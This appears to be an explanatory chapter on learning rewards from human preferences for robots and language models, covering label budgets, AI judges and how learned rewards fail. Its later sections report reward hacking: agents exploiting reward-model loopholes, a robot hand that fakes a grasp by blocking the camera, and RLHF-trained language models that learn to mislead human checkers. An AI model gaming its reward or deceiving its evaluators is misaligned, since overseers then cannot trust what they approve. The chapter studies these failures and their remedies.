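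The same paper shows that simulated results can mislead, because overall preferences worked well in simulation but failed on real toast. The simulated task was to put two objects into the right boxes, and the policy read the exact state. One overall preference per pair raised success from 4% with imitation to between 73% and 79%. Preferences on several criteria raised it to 84%, with a standard error of 9 points.

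### When one bit per attempt is enough

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, got large changes from very simple feedback. A WidowX arm makes 30 or 50 attempts at putting a cube on a plate, and the user selects the preferred 40%, so each attempt gets one bit. The policy then learns two distributions of behaviour: $p^+$, which imitates the selected attempts, and $p$, which imitates all successful ones so far. The next policy exaggerates the difference between them:

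$$p_w(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose the arm lifts the cube 10 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the selected attempts average 11 cm with the same spread. With $w = 1$, the new policy would average 11 cm. With $w = 5$, the value used in the simulated experiments, it would average 15 cm, higher than almost anything the user has seen. Repeating this update moves the robot towards behaviour that it would never have shown at the start.

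After three rounds and 150 attempts, the maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In a separate run, another 150 attempts cut the time for the task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts for most of the training. But height and speed can be measured with a ruler or a stopwatch, and in the simulated experiments a program did the ranking. The overall preference that failed on the toast had to combine several conflicting criteria.

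Luu and colleagues used even fewer labels on a Sawyer robot arm. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. A video model, pre-trained on recordings of everyday human activities, then measured how similar these clips were to thousands of unlabelled ones, and the learner applied each preference to similar unlabelled pairs. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the banana and 7 of 10 with the drawer. It succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task without the extra pairs, and with plain imitation in 2 of 10 with the banana and 4 of 10 with the drawer. With ten attempts per task, the advantage over imitation is fairly convincing, but the advantage over using the labels alone could be luck.

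Training on one score per attempt failed badly at peeling, where quality depends on every moment. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first taught a Kinova arm to peel by imitation. One expert then graded the thickness of the peel every half second in six categories and scored each whole peel from 0 to 9. Fine-tuning on both kinds of rating raised success from 3 to 5 out of 5 on apples and from 4 to 5 out of 5 on potatoes. When the reward was a graded score per trajectory, the robot succeeded twice on apples and never on potatoes. With a yes-or-no reward at every step, it never succeeded on either. Both simplified rewards therefore left the robot worse than it was before fine-tuning. The difference between five successes and none is clear, but five attempts are too few to establish the small improvement on potatoes.

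### Corrections in place of answers

The highest success rates come from systems in which people do more than answer queries. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to pack cosmetics, cap a pen, plug in a USB connector and fill a pencil case. When the robot is about to fail, the operator rewinds it to an earlier position, resets the scene and demonstrates the right movement by remote control. The failed segment and the correction form a preference pair with the same starting state. After three rounds, the robot succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts, based on 300 attempts for each combination of task and starting model. DAgger, an older method that only imitates the corrections, reached 80% to 88%.

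Each of these pairs includes a demonstration, so it holds far more than one bit of information. On the packing task, imitating the corrections alone gave 90% success after one round, and adding the preference loss raised this to 94%. When the objects lay in places that the robot's original training had never covered, adding the preference loss raised success from 75% to 91%. Learning from the comparison what not to do therefore helped mainly in unfamiliar situations.

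*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also infers preferences from an operator's interventions, and combines them with a reward for success. On five tasks with a real arm, average success was 82.5%, compared with 58% for the same kind of training without the inferred preferences. The operator controlled the robot for 32% of its steps during training, so counting only labels would miss most of this human effort.

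### Language models

Language models are by far the largest application of preference learning. The prompt and the text so far are the state, each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the finished response or conversation is the trajectory. The learner doesn't have to discover how its environment works, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. A pre-trained model also writes fluent text before raters give any labels, so they don't have to choose between two incoherent responses.

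Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT this way in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the reward model learned from between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. No robot experiment used nearly as many, but these labels covered many kinds of request, from summaries to stories, whereas an Atari agent needed 5,500 for a single game. The model could already write summaries and stories, so it only had to learn from the labels which ones people prefer.

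The labels still went out of date as the model improved. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic repeated the 2017 loop about once a week, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining both the reward model and the policy.

Human comparisons are one of several sources of labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a language model to judge which of two responses was less harmful according to written principles, and kept human labels for helpfulness. By 2026, AI judges were producing more labels than any team of human raters could, as in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments described earlier.

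Automatic checks have replaced human raters where a program can tell whether an answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems and for code that passed tests. This is still binary feedback on whole trajectories, often thousands of tokens long, but each label costs almost nothing. The first experiment used only such checks and a reward for the right format, and it raised the share of problems solved in a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, DeepSeek still used reward models fitted to preferences.

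Human labels can also be unreliable on questions of value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### AI-written labels for robots

Robotics has no comparable store of human comparisons. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created comparisons from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot. They paired an expert's attempt with a failed one, a recording of the right task with one of a different task, and a normal video with a partly reversed one, in which the robot seems to undo its work. The better recording in each pair is already known, so no one has to judge them. The resulting reward model can score new tasks from video and a written instruction. In each kind of use, robots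 that learned with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. The comparisons teach the model to recognise progress on a task, but not a particular person's preferences about how to do it, such as how they want a table wiped.

A general-purpose AI model can also act as the rater. *OSCAR* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether real robots had succeeded at their tasks, based on frames from 100 videos, half of them showing successes. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78 of the 100 videos. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes.

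Such a judge is more useful when the robot succeeds often. In the balanced test, 33 of the 38 attempts it labeled as successes were correct. If a robot succeeded in only 20 of 1,000 attempts, a judge with the same error rates would label about 13 of those 20 as successes, along with 98 failures. Only about one in eight of its success labels would be right, so a robot that imitated those attempts would mostly be imitating failures.

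### What makes harder tasks need more labels

The number of labels that was enough for one task is a poor guide to how many a harder task needs. This is partly an exploration problem, because raters can only choose among the things the robot does. Pre-training helps but doesn't remove the problem. In Rho and colleagues' laboratory, π0.5 failed every attempt at moving the cube until they had trained it on 100 demonstrations. The variety of the starting behaviour also mattered. In a simulated test, they trained one policy on demonstrations that carried a bowl at heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, and another on heights from 14 to 16 cm. Training on preferences raised the first policy's carrying height to about 24 cm, with more than 85% success. The second policy reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly half.

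Raters can answer fewer queries per hour when tasks are longer. If wiping the table takes a minute, a rater who watches two recordings side by side can answer at most 60 queries an hour, far fewer than the 750 assumed in earlier examples. Cutting the recordings into clips speeds up rating, but Torne and colleagues point out that two clips may show different stages of the task, which are hard to compare. Asking several questions per viewing also saves some time.

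Pre-trained models help with long tasks in two ways. A video model can extend a few labels to many recordings, as the banana and drawer experiments suggest. An already competent policy also seems to need less help identifying which moment decided the preference. In the two-armed tasks, a method that compared whole trajectories succeeded in 87% to 95% of attempts, only 3 to 7 percentage points below the method that compared actions state by state. But pre-training is not always enough, since the policy in the knife experiment was also pre-trained on demonstrations and still needed detailed grades.

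Good-or-bad labels provide very little information when successes are rare. If a robot lays the whole table correctly in 2% of attempts, each label carries 0.14 bits on average. Comparisons can still distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, and separate labels for the plates, the cup and the cutlery give credit for a partly laid table. Pre-training helps most when it makes success common enough to learn from. DeepSeek's starting model already solved about one competition problem in six, so one-bit checks had plenty of correct answers to reward. There is no evidence that the same checks would have worked on problems the model never solved.

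Pre-trained models help least with outcomes that a clip doesn't show. Neither a human rater nor an AI judge can tell from a clip whether a screw is tight or whether the robot pressed hard enough to scratch the table. Better measurements help more. Lin and colleagues' expert judged the thickness of the peel from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the policy also received force-sensor data. For a computer program, the equivalent measurement is running it. Checking a wiped table for bacteria takes a swab and a laboratory, so a robot that learned only from clips would learn to make tables look clean, whether or not bacteria remained.

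## Does the method really do without a hand-made reward?

A person can teach a robot to wipe a table by comparing clips, without writing a formula for a clean table. But in most experiments so far, the agent also got information about the goal in other ways. The learned reward is still a proxy for what people want, so an agent can exploit it just as it would a hand-made one.

### Where the goal still leaks in

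Many simulated robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over. If rewards are mostly positive, the robot can learn to stay on its feet from this alone. Christiano and colleagues removed this clue by letting the episodes run on and replacing the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games they hid the ends of episodes and covered the score with a black rectangle, because a reward model could have read it off the screen. Ibarz and colleagues did the same, and they think the hidden episode ends explain why the Seaquest agent never came up for air, since it lost less from the small penalty at the end of a game than it gained from the extra shooting time.

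Instructions to raters can contain most of a reward function. Contractors rating the ant had to put standing upright first and use speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. The official reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less than the raters' answers did. For an arm that reaches for a dot, raters had to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance to one in which it was near for a while and then far. The average distance can be the same in both clips, so this rule penalizes large distances disproportionately, as squaring the distance in a hand-made reward would.

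Knowledge of the reward can also enter through the choice of features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot-arm tasks. In the simplest, the arm must reach a target, and the true reward depends only on distance and effort. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs improved the agent drastically. In another task, where a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm, more labels, a larger network and error-free answers all failed. The agent improved greatly only when the researchers added a ready-made signal for "scratched". Both changes require someone who already knows what the reward depends on.

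The choice of an algorithm's settings can also draw on knowledge of the goal. Lee and colleagues, for example, tuned their algorithms on tasks with a known reward. Without a known reward, a designer could choose the settings whose reward model best predicts held-out labels, but Tien and colleagues found this unreliable. Some of their reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out labels led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

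Scripted teachers compute every answer from a hand-made reward, so experiments with them show that a learner can recover a reward somebody has already written. These experiments are useful evidence about how many labels a learner needs, but weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a reward. For those tasks, the main support is a few behaviours, such as the backflip, that people judged by eye. Someone with a new task can still write instructions and choose features, which is usually easier than writing a complete reward.

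### How a learned reward fails

At best, a reward model is accurate about behaviour like that in the labelled clips. The agent seeks the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose the table robot can choose among 1,000 wipes whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors have the same spread. The top-scoring wipe will score about 4.6 above average but be only 2.3 better. If another 1,000 wipes are unfamiliar to the model and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 3, the top-scoring one will score about 10 above average but be only 1 better. An agent that chooses by score will therefore prefer the unfamiliar wipes and gain less.

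The endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier came from a reward model trained only on labels from the start of training. An untrained player loses most points and rarely wins one, so the early clips probably gave clear evidence that losing a point is bad but little evidence that winning one is good. An agent that never misses the ball and never scores then earns close to the maximum learned reward.

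A reward model trained on labels from a whole training run can still fail when a different agent uses it. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the agent and the reward model together in any of the nine games, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new agents found loopholes in the reward model, so their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed.

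Tien and colleagues measured the same failure on their robot-arm tasks with 52,326 scripted labels and no fresh ones. The reward models predicted 93% to 98% of the test labels correctly. Agents trained on them succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding a person with a spoon and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for agents trained on the true reward. In nearly all the feeding recordings the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher scores for moving the spoon back, and the robot moved it towards the person's head and even behind it. The model scored this behaviour above successful feeding, so the fault lay in the learned reward rather than in the agent's training.

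*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) varies how strongly a planner optimises the learned reward. A simulated arm starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations of opening a drawer. Before each move, the planner generates 256 variations on this policy's next 20 actions, scores them with the learned reward, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Stronger optimisation puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring variations. The planner uses the true simulator, so it predicts the effects of its actions without error.

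One author labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true scores. A reward model trained on these labels agreed with 97% of held-out labels, the highest of any reward model in the study. With the weakest search on this learned reward, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. With strong search it never opened, and the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Strong search with the true reward opened the drawer every time.

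The trouble came mainly from 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by their true scores, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs didn't change that result. But when they kept only the 245 pairs the labeller could decide, hard search never opened the drawer, even with those pairs in the true order. A planner compares many near-identical plans, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hardest. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it mostly measures the easy distinctions. Another of the researchers' reward models was 88% accurate on held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true values.

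Harder search can also help, as it did at every label budget on a window-opening task. But a policy can learn bad behavior even as its success rate rises. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy against the Robometer reward model from the previous section. Success at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Suppose the reward model scores a success 0.9, handling the wrong object 0.6, and achieving nothing 0.1. Training then replaces attempts that achieve nothing with both successes and wrong-object attempts. The effect also appeared on a physical robot.

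### Testing the remedies

The table lists the average returns and success rates that Bakshi and Bose report for the imitation policy and several planners. All the planners except the calibrated one use hard search.

| Method | Drawer, 500 scripted labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no reward model | 898 (100%) | 898 (100%) | 1,111 (100%) |
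| True reward | 1,090 (100%) | 1,090 (100%) | 1,139 (100%) |
| Learned reward | 504 (55%) | 216 (0%) | 436 (75%) |
| Penalty for disagreement | 801 (100%) | 261 (10%) | 406 (80%) |
| Half of the labels on the planner's own behaviour | 834 (80%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Limit calibrated with 100 extra comparisons | 840 (100%) | 852 (100%) | 959 (100%) |

The most direct remedy is to keep labelling the agent's behaviour as it trains. When the agent starts to exploit a loophole, the rater sees clips of it and marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels. On the drawer task, moving half of a fixed number of labels to the planner's own behaviour raised success from 55% to 80%. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 100%, with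 a return of 975, about as good as with 2,000 labels on old recordings. Labelling during training therefore need not require more labels in total, but a rater has to be available throughout, and probably again whenever a new agent or a stronger planner uses the reward.

A penalty for uncertainty needs no extra labels. The planner in the table averages five reward models and subtracts their standard deviation, so it avoids behaviour the models disagree about. This fixed the drawer task with scripted labels but made almost no difference with human ones. Reward models trained on the same labels make the same mistakes, and their disagreement underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

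*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards when annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation, mostly in small grid worlds. Measuring disagreement requires several people to score the same behaviour, so three annotators would triple the number of labels. The experiments used programs as annotators. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which is false if a behaviour fools everyone.

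Another approach is to limit how far the agent may move from familiar behaviour. Bakshi and Bose prove how much a given move can cost. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors over $N$ candidate plans. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the $k$ top-scoring plans, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

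If the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the highest-scoring plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but this could be too high by 8. The 64 highest-scoring plans have an average predicted gain of only 1.3, but this could be too high by at most 0.9, so some gain is certain. Once $\sigma$ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees any gain.

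A designer has to know $\sigma$ to use this rule. The calibrated planner estimates it from 100 pairs of its own candidates, by checking how often the reward model orders them correctly. It succeeded in all 150 runs in the table, but it scored lower than plain imitation in every column. With the human labels, it did not search at all. So on these tasks it is safe mostly because it makes little use of the reward model, although it did beat imitation on the simulated hopper. The 100 comparisons also came from the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

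Tien and colleagues tried another limit, penalising their agent for leaving the distribution of the training recordings. The penalty relied on a learned network, which the agent also exploited, and performance fell further.

### Behaviour that only looks right

All these remedies assume that the rater would recognise the bad behaviour if she saw it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a person judged the attempts on a screen. The reward model may have predicted her answers perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

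Faking a grasp can get more approval than attempting a real one, even if the rater catches some of the fakes. Suppose she approves 95% of real grasps, 80% of fake ones and no failed attempts. If the robot hand can fake a grasp every time, real attempts must succeed more than 84% of the time to get more approval than faking. An agent that is still learning to grasp will be far below that, so it will learn to fake first and then have little incentive to stop.

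Fresh labels only make this worse, as with the rater who couldn't see the puddle. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help if all the reward models have learned the same wrong answer. A limit on movement helps only if the familiar behaviour contains no fakes, and checking the reward model against more of the same person's answers can't reveal a mistake she shares with it. Bakshi and Bose saw a hint of this when people supplied the 100 calibration comparisons. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs with comparisons from the author whose labels had trained the reward model, and in all 10 with the other author's comparisons. Shared bias may not be the whole explanation, because correcting for the many pairs that the first author had called ties also raised the result to 10 of 10.

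Most experiments can't detect this failure because their labels come from a scripted teacher, which uses the true reward directly and so isn't affected by camera angle. The best measurements come from experiments on language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers. After training on human preferences, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people wrongly approved its answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

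OpenAI addressed the problem with the hand by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because someone had understood how the hand was misleading people. Catching a table robot that pushes crumbs behind a vase likewise requires a second camera and a designer who thinks to check there. *CriticHack* proposes a more automatic check for the wrong-object problem. The check edits the recording to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its place, then scores the recording again. An attempt loses its score if it earned it by moving the wrong object. The check needs no labels, and it stopped training from increasing these failures on both simulated tasks and on the physical robot, but it addresses only this kind of error.

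### When people's answers beat the official reward

Hand-made rewards have the same weakness, and human answers sometimes work better. They beat the official reward on Enduro, as described earlier, and Ibarz and colleagues found that people taught BeamRider better than a scripted teacher did, probably because they also rewarded useful steps towards scoring. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip, which multiplied the speed of rotation by a factor that depended on height and other movements. The robot trained with it flipped, but less elegantly than the one trained with less than an hour of human answers.

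Rewarding useful steps can also backfire. In the exploration-heavy games, the rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The agent then repeated the approved movements without making progress, a failure Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater also punished deaths, which the official score ignores, and the agent became passive. The agent received new labels throughout these runs, but they didn't protect it from a rater with a mistaken idea of how to play.

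A designer can also keep a flawed reward and use the labels to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this on four simulated tasks where the obvious reward goes wrong. On a highway, for example, a reward for average speed teaches self-driving cars to block the on-ramp, so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. Their learner adds a correction $g$ to the hand-made reward:

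$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand-made}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the rater compares trajectories from the policy that exploits the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the hand-made reward already ranks a pair correctly, the loss discourages any change. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one. This lowers the reward for the blocked on-ramp and leaves the rest of the reward mostly unchanged.

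After two rounds of corrections, this method beat every competitor on three tasks and matched the best one on the highway task. With the full label budget, it matched or beat all of them on every task, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. On several tasks, the competitors' performance swung up and down or declined as labels were added, so a user would have needed the true reward to know when to stop. All the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, and each method was run three times. New agents could reuse the repaired rewards, but often couldn't reuse the frozen Atari models. On a diabetes insulin-dosing task, however, much longer training with the repaired rewards eventually made performance decline again.
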